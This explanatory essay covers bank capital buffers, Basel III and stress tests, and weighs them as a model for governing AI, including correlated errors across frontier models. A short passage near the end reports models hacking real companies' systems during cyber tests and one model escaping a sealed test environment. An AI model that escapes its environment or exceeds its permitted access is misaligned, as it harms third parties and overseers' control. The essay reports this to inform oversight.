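# Macroprudential bank regulation as a model for governing AI when crises cannot be predicted

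## Bank capital and the buffers added after 2008

Macroprudential bank regulation aims to keep the whole financial system working through a crisis, not just to keep individual banks safe. After the crash of 2007–09, its designers relied less on forecasting the next crisis and more on making banks able to survive one nobody had foreseen. Several writers propose the same approach for artificial intelligence (AI), where the next serious failure is also hard to predict, but how much of the banking model applies to AI is an open question.

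### Why capital absorbs any loss

A bank's balance sheet lists what the bank owns, mostly loans and securities, and where the money for those assets came from. Banks borrow most of that money from depositors, other banks and bondholders. The rest is the bank's capital, which comes from owners who bought shares or left past profits in the business. Capital is therefore a form of funding and not an asset. *Bank capital and liquidity*, a Bank of England primer (Farag, Harland and Nixon, 2013), calls the common talk of banks "holding" capital or "setting it aside" misleading for this reason. A bank with more capital has funded more of its loans with its owners' money and fewer with debt, which does not mean it has more idle cash.

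Suppose a bank has assets of $1,000 million, funded by $940 million from depositors and other lenders and $60 million from its owners. If loans worth $15 million go bad, the assets fall to $985 million, but the bank still owes $940 million, so the owners' share falls to $45 million. The owners would lose the same amount whether the cause was a property slump, a fraud, a pandemic or a war. The bank would owe more than it owns only if losses exceeded $60 million.

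Capital absorbs losses whatever their cause, which makes it attractive to a regulator who distrusts forecasts. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where senior officials from central banks and supervisory agencies agree common standards, built its response to the 2008 crisis on this property. *Basel III* (2010) sets out that response and gives its aim as improving banks' ability to absorb shocks "whatever the source".

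A bank can own more than it owes and still run out of cash if depositors withdraw their money faster than it can sell its loans. The Basel Committee noted that many banks with adequate capital got into difficulties this way early in the crisis, and it wrote a separate rule requiring banks to own enough easily sold assets to cover thirty days of heavy withdrawals. The capital buffers described below protect against losses but do not by themselves stop a run.

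### Weighing assets by their risk

The amount of capital a bank needs depends on what it owns. A portfolio of government bonds is less likely to lose 60 than a portfolio of loans to new restaurants, so regulators compare capital with risk-weighted assets, which are the sum of the bank's assets after each is multiplied by a weight for its riskiness. Suppose the bank in the example has 400 of business loans with a weight of 100%, 400 of mortgages with a weight of 50%, and 200 of government bonds with a weight of zero (all hypothetical weights). Its risk-weighted assets are 400 + 200 + 0 = 600, and its capital ratio is 60 divided by 600, or 10%.

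The weights come either from a fixed table that regulators write or from the bank's own statistical models, which a supervisor must approve. The choice makes a large difference. In *On the comparison of capital requirements for global systemically important banks*, Baudino, Beissinger and colleagues (2026) gathered the published figures of 29 of the world's largest banks, which together own about 70% of all bank assets. They could recalculate the weights for the banks in the euro area's banking union, Canada, Switzerland and Japan. At the median bank in that group, risk-weighted assets were 28% of total assets as reported, and 44% when fixed weights replaced the banks' models for the same loans. A capital ratio of 10% on the first basis would be about 6% on the second.

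### How a loss at one bank spreads

After its loss the example bank has capital of 45 against risk-weighted assets of roughly 600, which is 7.5%. Suppose its frightened creditors want the ratio back at 10%. New shareholders are hard to find in a crisis, so the quick way to restore the ratio is to shrink. Capital of 45 is 10% of 450, so the bank must cut its risk-weighted assets by 150, which is a quarter of the total and ten times the loss of 15. It does this by selling securities and refusing to renew loans.

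One bank short of capital can sell securities and stop renewing loans with little effect on the market. But when many do so in the same month, their sales push prices down, and every other bank that owns the same securities must write them down, which reduces its capital and gives it a reason to sell. Firms that cannot renew their loans fail and default on their other debts. Banks also lend to one another, so one bank's failure causes losses at others.

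Each bank in this chain may be acting sensibly. Borio (2003) made this point in *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation*, four years before the crisis began. A firm that sees danger has good reason to tighten its lending and sell risky positions, but if all firms do so together, each can end up worse off because their combined actions increase the danger. The Basel Committee later described the worst months of the crisis in much the same way, as a loop in which losses reduced banks' capital, lower capital reduced credit, and reduced credit led to further losses.

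### What failed in 2007–09

Banks entered the crisis with too little capital for the risks they had taken. According to the Basel Committee, the banking sectors of many countries had built up debt-funded exposures on and off their balance sheets while the amount and quality of their capital gradually declined. The off-balance-sheet exposures were held in legally separate vehicles whose assets the banks later had to take back. Quality mattered because regulators had counted several kinds of funding as capital, some of them closer to debt than to ownership, but losses came out of retained profits, which belong to shareholders. The rules also missed some of the most damaging exposures, including complex trading positions and the off-balance-sheet vehicles, so a bank could report a comfortable capital ratio shortly before it needed rescue. Governments ended up providing unprecedented amounts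 of capital and guarantees, which put taxpayers at risk of losses.

Banks made matters worse by continuing to pay dividends and bonuses as their capital ratios fell and they cut lending, according to the Basel Committee's *Buffer usability and cyclicality in the Basel framework* (2022). Its chart compares the dividends that large banks paid in 2007–09 with their losses. The most extreme case is Lloyds TSB, a British bank, whose dividends equalled 167% of its losses. Even a bank that wasn't greedy had reason to keep paying, because investors read a dividend cut as a sign of weakness. No bank wanted to be the first to cut, even where all of them would have been safer if all had cut together.

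After the American mortgage crisis, the Basel Committee concluded that every country had to make its banks more resilient to shocks from home and abroad, rather than that supervisors should have forecast the crisis. It cited the speed with which crises travel and the "unpredictable nature of future crises". Countries with little direct exposure to the mortgage crisis had also suffered, through the collapse in trade and cross-border credit.

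### One bank's safety and the system's

Regulators and economists were already using the word "macroprudential" before the crisis, but loosely. Borio was an economist at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which acts as a bank for central banks and hosts the Basel Committee. His 2003 paper built on earlier statements of the idea and sharply distinguished two aims of regulation. Microprudential regulation tries to limit distress at individual institutions, ultimately to protect their depositors and investors, while macroprudential regulation tries to limit distress across the whole system, ultimately to spare the economy the lost output that follows.

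He explained the difference by comparing the financial system to a portfolio of securities, with each security standing for one bank. A microprudential regulator cares equally about large losses on every security. A macroprudential regulator first decides how large a loss the whole portfolio can be permitted to make, then sets stricter rules for the securities that contribute most to that loss. Correlation is therefore central, because ten banks that would all fail in the same week are a greater threat than ten that would fail in ten different years, even if each bank taken alone looks equally risky.

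The two approaches also differ on where risk comes from. The microprudential approach treats it as coming from outside, so a bank can only prepare for it, while the macroprudential approach holds that banks partly create it through the lending booms and forced sales they take part in. Borio argued that making each bank sound is therefore neither necessary for a stable system, since some failures do little harm, nor sufficient, since stability also depends on how each bank pursues its own soundness. The BIS's *Macroprudential frameworks* (2014) likens a standard that ignores the state of the financial system to a speed limit that stays the same regardless of traffic.

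System-wide risk has a time dimension and a cross-sectional dimension. The time dimension is the build-up of risk over years, typically while credit is growing fast, losses are low and everyone feels safe. The cross-sectional dimension is how a shock spreads at a given moment, through the debts banks owe each other, the kinds of assets they hold in common, and a few institutions so large or connected that others cannot do without them. Coelho and Restoy (2024), in *Capital buffers and the micro-macro nexus*, argue that capital buffers address both dimensions. Over time, they say, buffers make the system more resilient and dampen booms and busts, and across institutions they make shocks less likely to spread.

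Protecting individual banks and protecting the financial system both call for more capital in good years, but the two aims can conflict in a downturn. Coelho and Restoy observe that the supervisor of a single bank will then tend to put that bank's stability first and favour keeping its capital in place, while a macroprudential authority will worry that banks preserving their capital will lend too little and deepen the slump. The same pool of capital has to serve both aims. Much of Basel III is meant to ensure that banks hold enough capital before a crisis and can use it once the crisis has come.

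### The Basel III stack

Bank capital requirements come in layers, which regulators call the capital stack. The bottom layer is a minimum that a bank must meet at all times. Above it are buffers, which a bank may use up in bad times. Under *Buffers above the regulatory minimum*, a chapter of the Basel Committee's current rules, a bank whose capital has fallen into the buffer range can carry on business as normal and faces constraints only on its payouts. If its capital falls below the minimum, the authorities treat the bank as no longer viable and hand it to the agency that winds down failing banks.

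| Layer | Size | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 4.5% of risk-weighted assets | Keeps a working bank clear of insolvency |
| Conservation buffer | 2.5% of risk-weighted assets | Absorbs losses in any period of stress |
| Countercyclical buffer | Normally 0 to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets | Adds protection in good times, for release in bad ones |
| Surcharge for systemically important banks | 1 to 3.5% of risk-weighted assets for global banks | Lowers the chance of failure where failure would do most harm |
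| Leverage ratio | 3% of total exposures, more for the largest banks | Backstop in case the risk weights are wrong |

The first four layers must consist of common equity, meaning ordinary shares and retained profits, because the crisis had shown that this is the capital that absorbs losses. In addition to the 4.5% minimum, a bank must meet two minimums that count other instruments as well. Common equity plus certain perpetual instruments that rank just above shares, together known as Tier 1 capital, must reach 6%, and the total must reach 8% when long-dated debt that ranks behind ordinary creditors is also counted.

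The conservation buffer most clearly reflects the idea that a regulator need not know what is coming, because it is the same 2.5% for every bank in every year. The Basel Committee wrote that even without a credit bubble it expected banks to build a buffer against severe shocks that "could emanate from many sources".

The countercyclical buffer belongs to the time dimension. A national authority raises it when it judges that credit is growing too fast and lowers it when the danger passes or losses arrive. Some authorities now keep it above zero in ordinary times so that they can release it after an unexpected shock. The authority announces an increase up to twelve months ahead, which gives banks time to save profits or issue shares, but a cut takes effect at once. A bank that lends in several countries must meet an average of their rates, weighted by its private lending in each. If half its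 private lending is in a country with a rate of 2% and half in a country with a rate of zero, its own rate is 1%, wherever it has its head office. Countries on the committee must apply each other's rates to their own banks, up to 2.5%, so a bank cannot avoid a country's stricter rate by lending there from abroad.

The surcharge belongs to the cross-sectional dimension. The Basel Committee scores the world's largest banks on five equally weighted measures: size, connections to other institutions, how hard their services would be to replace, complexity, and business across borders. Under its *Systemically important bank buffers*, a higher score puts a bank in a higher band, with surcharges starting at 1% of risk-weighted assets. The committee initially left the top band, at 3.5%, empty. If a bank grows into it, a new band with a higher surcharge opens above it. This is partly meant to discourage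 banks from becoming more dangerous to others. Countries can set similar surcharges for banks that are systemically important only domestically.

The leverage ratio addresses the weakness described above, that all these percentages depend on an estimate of risk. It divides Tier 1 capital by total exposures, without risk weights. A second bank, also with assets of 1,000, might use its models to calculate risk-weighted assets of 280. It would then need only about 25 in common equity to meet a 9% requirement, plus about 4 in the perpetual instruments that fill up the Tier 1 minimum. The 3% leverage minimum would require 30 in Tier 1 capital, slightly more than the combined 29. The largest global banks must also meet a leverage buffer equal to half their surcharge. Baudino and colleagues report that American regulators adopted that formula only in April 2026 and had previously applied a flat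 2% buffer to all eight of their global banks.

Few countries apply the stack in its textbook form. Supervisors add requirements for risks specific to individual banks. In the United States, under the main set of rules, a buffer based on a stress test replaces the conservation buffer for large banks. The test calculates how a bank would fare in a specified bad scenario, and the resulting buffer cannot fall below 2.5%.

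### Automatic limits on payouts

A buffer that a bank may use up needs a rule that makes the bank refill it, and the events of 2007–09 suggested that the rule should restrict payouts. Once a bank's common equity falls into the buffer range, it must keep a set share of its earnings. The limit covers dividends, share buybacks, discretionary bonuses and optional payments on the perpetual instruments, but not lending. The rules divide the range between the 4.5% minimum and the top of the bank's buffers into four equal bands. The bank must retain 40% of its earnings in the highest band, 60% in the next, then 80%, and 100% in the band just above the minimum. A bank with no earnings may make no net payouts while it is in the range. A bank can exceed these limits if it raises new capital from investors equal to the excess.

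The limits on payouts are deliberately mild when a bank first enters its buffers. The Basel Committee says it did not want limits so harsh that banks would treat the top of the buffer as the real minimum and refuse to use it. In the Committee's survey of its members, eight of thirteen jurisdictions used graduated limits, but five banned all payouts as soon as a bank entered its buffers. A bank that fears such a ban has a motive to cut its lending to stay out of its buffers.

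An automatic rule also reduces the signalling problem. If every bank with a depleted buffer must retain profits, a smaller dividend reveals little beyond what the published capital ratio already shows. The rule also prevents a bank's own optimism from determining its payouts. The current text calls it unacceptable for a bank with depleted buffers to justify generous payouts by predicting a recovery. Shareholders and staff, rather than depositors, must bear the cost if the recovery does not arrive.

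### The example worked through

The bank from the beginning has assets of 1,000, risk-weighted assets of 600 and common equity of 60, a ratio of 10%. Say that it faces a countercyclical rate of 1% and a surcharge of 1%. It must then have:

4.5% minimum + 2.5% conservation + 1% countercyclical + 1% surcharge = 9%

That comes to 54, so the bank has 6 to spare. Suppose the bank also has 21 of perpetual instruments and low-ranking debt that count towards the wider 6% and 8% minimums. Without them, it would have to use more common equity to meet those minimums, and that equity would no longer count towards its buffers.

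The unforeseen loss of 15 reduces common equity to 45. If risk-weighted assets stay at 600, the ratio is 7.5%, which is 3 percentage points above the minimum and 1.5 points below the full 9%. The bank has survived with its ratio inside the buffer, which is divided into four bands of 1.125 points each between 4.5% and 9%. The ratio is in the second band from the top.

| Share of earnings to retain | Before release (buffers reach 9%) | After release (buffers reach 8%) |
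|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.5% to 5.375%, and on to 5.625% | 4.5% to 5.375% |
| 80% | 5.625% to 6.75% | 5.375% to 6.25% |
| 60% | **6.75% to 7.875%** | 6.25% to 7.125% |
| 40% | 7.875% to 9% | **7.125% to 8%** |
| None | Above 9% | Above 8% |

So the bank must retain 60% of its earnings. If it earns 10 the next year, it keeps 6 and may pay out 4, and its capital ratio rises to 51/600, or 8.5%.

If the authority then releases the countercyclical buffer by cutting the rate from 1% to zero, the bank's capital stays the same, but the top of the restricted range drops to 8% and each band narrows to 0.875 percentage points. At 7.5%, the bank is now in the highest band and must retain only 40% of its earnings. It keeps 4 out of earnings of 10, and its resulting ratio of 8.2% is above the restricted range.

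The effect on lending may matter more than the effect on dividends. A bank that wanted to escape all payout limits immediately, without raising new capital, would have to shrink its risk-weighted assets until its capital of 45 met the full requirement. With a 9% requirement, it would have to cut them by 100, from 600 to 500. Releasing the buffer lowers the requirement to 8%, so the bank would only have to cut them by 37.5, to 562.5. This removes more than half of the pressure to sell assets and refuse loans, which spreads one bank's losses to others. Whether real banks respond this way is an empirical question.

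By the same arithmetic, the bank can lose only 33 before it reaches the 4.5% minimum. A loss of 40 would leave common equity of 20, or 3.3%, and the authorities would step in to wind the bank down even though its assets still exceeded its debts. The result would be the same whether the loss came from fraud or from a war, and a prediction would have helped only if it had led to a larger buffer.

A capital buffer works without anyone knowing which shock will come, but somebody must still decide how large it is. Officials arrived at the 9% by choosing the size of each layer, and the Basel Committee describes the surcharges for both global and domestic banks as matters of policy judgement that analysis can inform. Regulators working from the same international agreement have set different requirements. According to Baudino and colleagues, the binding requirement for common equity at the largest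 banks at the end of 2025 averaged about 8% of risk-weighted assets in Canada and about 11% in the United Kingdom, though Canada's regulator also expected its banks to keep a further 3.5% that was not legally binding.

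## How bank stress tests work

A stress test is one way for officials to decide how large a bank's buffer should be. They write down a bad scenario, such as a deep recession, and calculate how far each bank's capital ratio would fall in it. The scenario does not have to match the crisis that comes, because capital absorbs losses of any kind. But a harsher scenario produces a larger buffer, so the choice of scenario matters even if the regulator does not claim to forecast crises.

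### From a scenario to a capital ratio

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, tests banks with assets of $100 billion or more. It tests the larger ones every year and the smaller ones generally every other year (Federal Reserve, 2026). Its latest results, published in June 2026, cover 32 banks.

The Fed begins with a scenario. Its 2026 scenario was a severe global recession in which American unemployment rises by 5.5 percentage points to 10%, output falls by 4.6%, house prices by 30%, commercial property prices by 39% and share prices by 58% (Federal Reserve, 2026). The banks supply data on their finances and the riskiness of their assets. The Fed used the banks' trading positions on a single date, 17 October 2025, and acknowledges that another date could have produced different losses.

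The Fed's own models then project each bank's losses and revenue over nine quarters. Loss rates depend heavily on the type of loan. In the Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026), banks lose 17.1% of their credit card loans but only 1.5% of their ordinary domestic mortgages. For all 32 banks together, the sum looks like this:

| Nine quarters of the 2026 scenario | $ billion |
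|---|---|
| Revenue after running costs | 719.0 |
| Provisions for bad loans | −634.7 |
| Trading losses and defaults by trading partners | −37.1 |
| Credit losses on securities | −6.5 |
| Other losses | −39.5 |
| Income before tax | 1.2 |

The Fed's headline loss figure is $708 billion, slightly less than the deductions in the table, because the provisions in the table also include reserves for future losses.

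Over the whole period the banks roughly break even, but their combined capital ratio drops from 12.8% to 11.2% in the fourth quarter before recovering to 12.7%. It drops because the losses arrive before the banks have earned the revenue to cover them. Supervisors therefore look at the lowest capital ratio during the period, since a bank that runs out of capital in the first year fails before it can recover.

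Heavy loan losses do not always mean a large fall in capital. Synchrony, which specialises in credit cards, has the highest loan loss rate of any bank, 20.7%, but card lending is so profitable that its capital ratio falls only from 12.6% to 12.5%. Capital One has a lower loss rate, 17.1%, but its revenue does not cover its losses, and its capital ratio falls from 14.3% to 11.0%. The lowest ratio of any bank is First Citizens' 6.7%, which is still above the 4.5% minimum.

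The Fed assumes that each bank's assets stay roughly the same size during a stress test, so a bank cannot pass by refusing to renew loans. This suits the macroprudential aim of keeping credit flowing, but it also means the calculation leaves out the forced asset sales through which one bank's losses reach others.

*Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the fall of 1.6 percentage points was the smallest since the Fed reformed the test in 2020. The largest in the past seven years was 2.8 points, in 2024, according to S&P Global (2026). Not all of the difference reflects improvement in the banks. The Fed attributes much of the change since 2025, when the fall was 1.8 points, to higher projected interest income. That came partly from the banks' strong recent earnings, which the Fed's models carry forward into the recession, and partly from a scenario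 in which interest rates fall less. The 2025 test also covered only 22 banks.

### The 2009 test

American supervisors ran the first test of this kind during the financial panic of early 2009, when investors did not know how much the largest banks would lose or what the government would do with the weakest. On 10 February the Treasury announced a simultaneous examination of all 19 American-owned bank holding companies with more than $100 billion in assets. Together they held two-thirds of the banking system's assets and more than half of its loans.

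The Federal Reserve's design paper, *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009), sets out two scenarios. The baseline averaged private economists' forecasts, and the "more adverse" scenario assumed a longer and deeper recession.

| | Baseline, 2009 | Baseline, 2010 | More adverse, 2009 | More adverse, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output | −2.0% | 2.1% | −3.3% | 0.5% |
| Unemployment | 8.4% | 8.8% | 8.9% | 10.3% |
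| Change in house prices | −14% | −4% | −22% | −7% |

The Fed wanted its harsher scenario to be "severe but plausible" and said it was not a worst case. Based on the accuracy of past forecasts, it estimated a roughly one in ten chance that unemployment would average at least 10.3% in 2010. The economy worsened while the examiners were working, and by late April forecasters expected 9.3%, a third of the way from the milder scenario to the harsher one.

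The banks first estimated their own losses and revenue, using ranges of loss rates that the supervisors gave them. Fed chairman Ben Bernanke said in a speech, *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009), that more than 150 examiners and analysts then spent ten weeks reviewing these estimates. They looked for missing information and over-optimistic assumptions, adjusted the figures and checked them against their own models. Because they reviewed all 19 banks together, they could see when one bank expected much smaller losses than its rivals on similar loans.

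The Federal Reserve reported the results in a paper with the same title as the design paper, *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009). It estimated losses of $599 billion in the more adverse scenario. The banks would lose 9.1% of their loans over two years, a higher rate than American commercial banks had suffered in any two years since 1920, including during the Depression. Revenue would cover $363 billion of the losses. The supervisors wanted every bank to finish 2010 with Tier 1 capital above 6% of risk-weighted assets and common equity above 4%. Ten of the 19 banks fell short, by a total of $185 billion.

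Almost all of the shortfall was in common equity. The ten banks had enough Tier 1 capital, but too much of it consisted of preferred shares, which rank ahead of common shares. A bank could therefore close much of its gap without raising new money by persuading investors to swap their preferred shares for common ones. Citigroup's shortfall dropped from $92.6 billion to $5.5 billion, largely through such swaps. By the time the results came out, swaps, asset sales and better earnings than the scenario assumed had reduced the total to $74.6 billion, including $33.9 billion at Bank of America. The ten banks had a month to write a plan and until early November to carry it out.

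Supervisors normally keep the findings of bank examinations secret. This time they published their methods on 24 April and, on 7 May, each bank's projected losses by type of loan, its revenue and its shortfall. However, the Congressional Oversight Panel (2009), which monitored the rescue programmes for Congress, noted that they had released results only for the adverse scenario.

### The public money behind it

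Telling the public in the middle of a panic that ten large banks need more capital could easily start a run on them. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, the law professor Kathryn Judge explains that the supervisors took this risk because Congress had already approved $700 billion, which the Treasury could use to recapitalise any bank that failed to raise enough from investors. She argues that regulators hesitate to run a public exercise that may reveal bad news unless they can contain the damage. Without the money, they would have had a motive to choose a mild scenario, and investors, knowing this, would have had little reason to believe a good result.

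The Treasury offered the money on terms that encouraged banks to raise capital elsewhere first. It would buy preferred shares paying 9% a year, convertible into common equity at 10% below the bank's share price on 9 February. No bank applied. Ross, Rhee and Metrick record in *Guarantees and Capital Infusions in Response to Financial Crises* that nine of the ten filled their capital gaps privately, while the tenth, the car-finance company GMAC, received public capital through a separate programme for the motor industry. Treasury officials saw the lack of applications as a sign of success. Ross and colleagues say banks may also have stayed away because they feared the cost or the stigma.

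The promise of capital had a downside even though no bank used it. By testing only the 19 largest banks and standing ready to recapitalise them, the government seemed to mark them as too big to fail. Ross and colleagues recount that the rating agency Moody's upgraded the debt of the six largest because it expected government support, and that Standard & Poor's said it would have rated Citigroup four notches lower without that support.

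### How investors reacted

If the test gave investors new information, bank share prices should have moved when the news came out. Two groups of economists checked this with event studies, which compare a share's actual return over a few days with the return predicted from the market as a whole. *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity* (Peristiani, Morgan and Savino, 2010) examines the 18 tested banks with publicly traded shares. All the banks received the news on the same days, so their returns are not independent observations. *Banking stress test effects on returns and risks* (Neretina, Sahin and de Haan, 2014) repeats the exercise with a correction for this.

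| Unexpected share return, banks with a shortfall | Peristiani and colleagues | Neretina and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Late February: government explains its plans | 24.6%, significant | 31.6%, significant |
| Early May: results published | 12.8%, significant | 17.3%, not significant |

Peristiani and colleagues suspected that shares rose on news of a shortfall because investors had feared something worse. They used each bank's share-price reaction in February to estimate the shortfall investors had expected. With that estimate held constant, the shares of banks with larger shortfalls did do worse in May. They concluded that investors already knew which banks were short of capital but not by how much. Neretina and colleagues found no reliable effect of the May results on share prices, though the cost of insuring the banks' debt against default did fall, most clearly for the banks that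 had passed.

The evidence that the published results informed investors is fairly weak, because it comes from only 18 banks and a few days of trading. The evidence for the February reaction is stronger, since the reaction still appears under the stricter method. Over those three days, before any test results existed, the Treasury published the terms on which it would supply capital, and Bernanke told Congress that the government would not use the test as a reason to nationalise banks. Share prices moved most in response to news about how the government would treat the banks that fell short.

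*Stress Test Success and Bank Opacity* (Morgan, 2011) argues that the test helped end the panic by supplying information, if a lack of information was the basic problem. But investors may have calmed down because they learned that public money was available and on what terms, which fits the February reaction at least as well. The two explanations are hard to separate because the government announced the test and the money together.

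### The stress capital buffer

The 2009 buffer was a one-time requirement, and the Fed said at the time that it was not a new capital standard. Congress made stress testing permanent in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American financial reform after the crisis. The Federal Reserve's *Policy Statement on the Scenario Design Framework for Stress Testing* cites the act as a legal basis for the current tests. From 2011 the Fed also reviewed large banks' plans for dividends and share buybacks each year, and could object to a plan if the bank's capital or planning looked too weak. Neretina and colleagues count five banks that failed that review in 2014.

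Since 2020 the result has instead fed into each bank's capital requirement, through a formula:

stress capital buffer = (starting capital ratio − lowest projected ratio) + four quarters of planned dividends, with a floor of 2.5%

The dividends, like everything else in the formula, are a percentage of risk-weighted assets. They appear separately because the projection assumes that the bank pays none on its ordinary shares. Take a bank whose ratio starts at 12.0% and falls to 9.2% in the scenario, and which plans dividends worth 0.4%:

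(12.0% − 9.2%) + 0.4% = 3.2%

Adding the 4.5% minimum to the 3.2% buffer gives a requirement of 7.7%, before any surcharge or countercyclical buffer. A bank that enters the scenario with exactly 7.7% could lose 2.8 points, pay its dividends and still have 4.5%. If the ratio fell by only 1.5 points, the formula would give 1.9%, so the 2.5% floor would apply. The buffer depends on how far the ratio falls, not where it starts, so a bank that falls from 15.0% to 12.2% gets the same 3.2% buffer. A bank whose capital drops below its requirement faces the automatic limits on payouts described earlier.

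In the June 2026 results, the capital ratios of only nine of the 32 banks fell by more than 2.5 points. For most of the others, unless they planned large dividends, the formula would set the buffer at its 2.5% floor, the same level that the Basel Committee prescribes for every bank without a test. The 2026 results did not change any bank's buffer, however, because the Fed had voted in February to leave the existing buffers in place until 2027 while it revised its models. In September it finalised changes meant to make the test more transparent and its results less volatile.

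### Other kinds of test

A stress test that used the same scenario every year would tend to produce small buffers at the wrong time, after several good years. Banks then report high profits and few bad loans, and models that extrapolate from those figures project a milder downturn. The Bank of England therefore makes its scenarios harsher when it judges that risks are building up and milder after they have materialised, so a boom in credit or house prices leads to a steeper hypothetical crash. The American test does something similar, but more mechanically. Unemployment peaked at 10% in both the 2025 and 2026 scenarios, but it started from 4.1% in the first and 4.5% in the second, so the shock was larger when the labour market was stronger.

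Harsher scenarios still leave out how firms affect one another. A system-wide exploratory exercise tries to include these effects. The Bank of England ran one in 2023 and 2024 with about 50 firms, including banks, insurers, pension funds and hedge funds. It described a sudden market shock and asked each firm what it would sell and where it would try to borrow. The Bank then combined the answers, estimated their effect on markets and asked the firms to respond again under the new conditions. The Bank found that some funds were counting on loans that the banks did not intend to make, which could not have been discovered by examining either group alone. The exercise was meant to improve understanding of the system and did not set capital requirements for the firms.

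In all of these tests, officials choose the shock first, and some tests did not include the shock that followed. A reverse stress test starts from the bank's failure and works backwards to what could cause it. British regulators have required banks to run them since 2010. The example bank in the previous section could lose 33 before its capital reached the 4.5% minimum. Its managers would look for events that could cost that much, such as defaults on a little over 8% of its business loans, defaults on about 4% of its business loans and mortgages together, or a single fraud. They would also have to consider a run by depositors, which a projection of the capital ratio would not reveal.

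## The case for a full AI counterpart to bank regulation

The Bank of England's system-wide exercise revealed a mismatch that no inspection of a single firm could have found. Some writers believe AI has similar weaknesses and that nobody is well placed to find them. Governments and AI companies mostly examine one model or one company at a time, testing each new model for dangerous abilities and deciding whether its safeguards are good enough. But frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, use similar methods, train on much of the same data and hire some of the same contractors. Each could pass its own review even if all their models shared a flaw. People who hold this view want an authority that watches the whole AI industry and safety requirements that rise as danger builds up across it, as banking got after 2008.

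### Technoprudentialism

Ian Bremmer, founder of the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, who then led the AI company Inflection, named this approach "technoprudentialism" in *The AI power paradox* (2023). They defined it as finding and reducing the risks that AI poses to global stability without choking off innovation, and compared it to the macroprudential work of the Financial Stability Board, the Bank for International Settlements and the International Monetary Fund. They started from a premise close to that of the bank reformers, that nobody can predict how AI will develop or what harm it will do, and argued that nobody can therefore write complete rules for it in advance.

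They proposed three international bodies. A scientific panel would establish the facts, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. An arrangement like an arms-control treaty would limit the race between the United States and China. The third, the Geotechnology Stability Board, would deal with crises. It is modeled on the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 group of large economies created after 2008 to watch for risks that cross borders.

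The new board would assess weaknesses in the global system, coordinate national regulators, and pool expertise to prevent or respond to AI crises. It would deal directly with the largest technology companies, which Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023) compares to systemically important banks, and stop them from moving to the country with the weakest rules. It would also govern open models, which anyone can download. If someone uploaded an extremely dangerous one, the board could take it down or direct national authorities to do so.

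Bremmer and Suleyman chose finance as a model partly because rival powers cooperate there. GZERO Media's *Can the world learn how to govern artificial intelligence* summarises Bremmer's argument that the United States, China and Europe work together in the financial bodies despite their conflicts. Eurasia Group's *Technoprudentialism* (2023) describes macroprudential governance as largely above normal politics, because everyone recognises financial stability as a vital public good.

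Bremmer and Suleyman do not say how the board would measure danger, what would make a model dangerous enough to remove, who would vote, or what law would give the board its power. The takedown power is especially hard to picture, because they also say that governments can do little to stop a model from spreading once someone has trained it. They borrowed the institution that coordinates financial regulators, but their proposal has no counterpart to the capital buffers that those regulators require. Capital absorbs losses that nobody prevented, whereas the proposal's first principle is precaution. Because some harms may be irreversible, Bremmer and Suleyman want governments to prevent them rather than soften them afterwards, and they want developers to have to show that their systems are safe.

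Three years later, in August, their model institution, the Financial Stability Board (2026), published a letter in which its chair, Andrew Bailey, warned G20 finance ministers and central bankers about the cyber risk from frontier models. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, reported that Bailey also asked firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies".

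### Weaknesses that companies share

That summer several frontier developers disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) connected incidents at Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI to one contractor, Irregular, which had mistakenly left its test environment open to the internet. In one exercise, Irregular had also invented a target company whose name matched a real website. The evidence for a common cause is clearest for Meta and Anthropic. According to CTV News' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, Irregular said Meta's incident was the "exact same" test environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed. Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) instead describes the main OpenAI case as a model escaping a sealed environment.

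An inspector who looked only at Meta would have seen one accident with one contractor. Only an inspector who could see several companies would have noticed that they depended on the same test environment. In banking terms, this was a common exposure, like many banks owning the same securities, rather than contagion, in which one firm's failure brings down another.

Models from different companies may also make the same mistakes without sharing a supplier. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and about 12,000 multiple-choice questions, the other with 71 models and about 14,000. When two models both got a question wrong, the average pair chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with about 13% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the second,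 the figures were 60% and 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. If that pattern holds, the industry's models will become less diverse as they improve.

The same paper gives two examples of why this matters. A model that grades another model's answers tends to mark a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake, so using one company's model to check another's gives less protection than it seems. In a simulated job market, 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About a fifth of the applicants got no interview anywhere. If each employer had instead picked applicants independently and at random, only about 0.3% (0.75 to the 20th power) would have got none. Some of that gap is harmless, since sensible employers would also agree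 about the weakest applicants.

This last difficulty affects most of the evidence. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions with known outcomes, and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. These figures are hard to interpret, because two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, since each outcome would put them both off by the same amount. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that any measure of excessive agreement depends on what one counts as independence and on which models and questions one includes. There is good evidence that models share wrong answers more often than chance predicts, but it is less clear how much of that sharing should worry a regulator. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure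 Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that counting providers may overstate diversity, so an auditor should measure how similarly the models behave and check the result against real failures.

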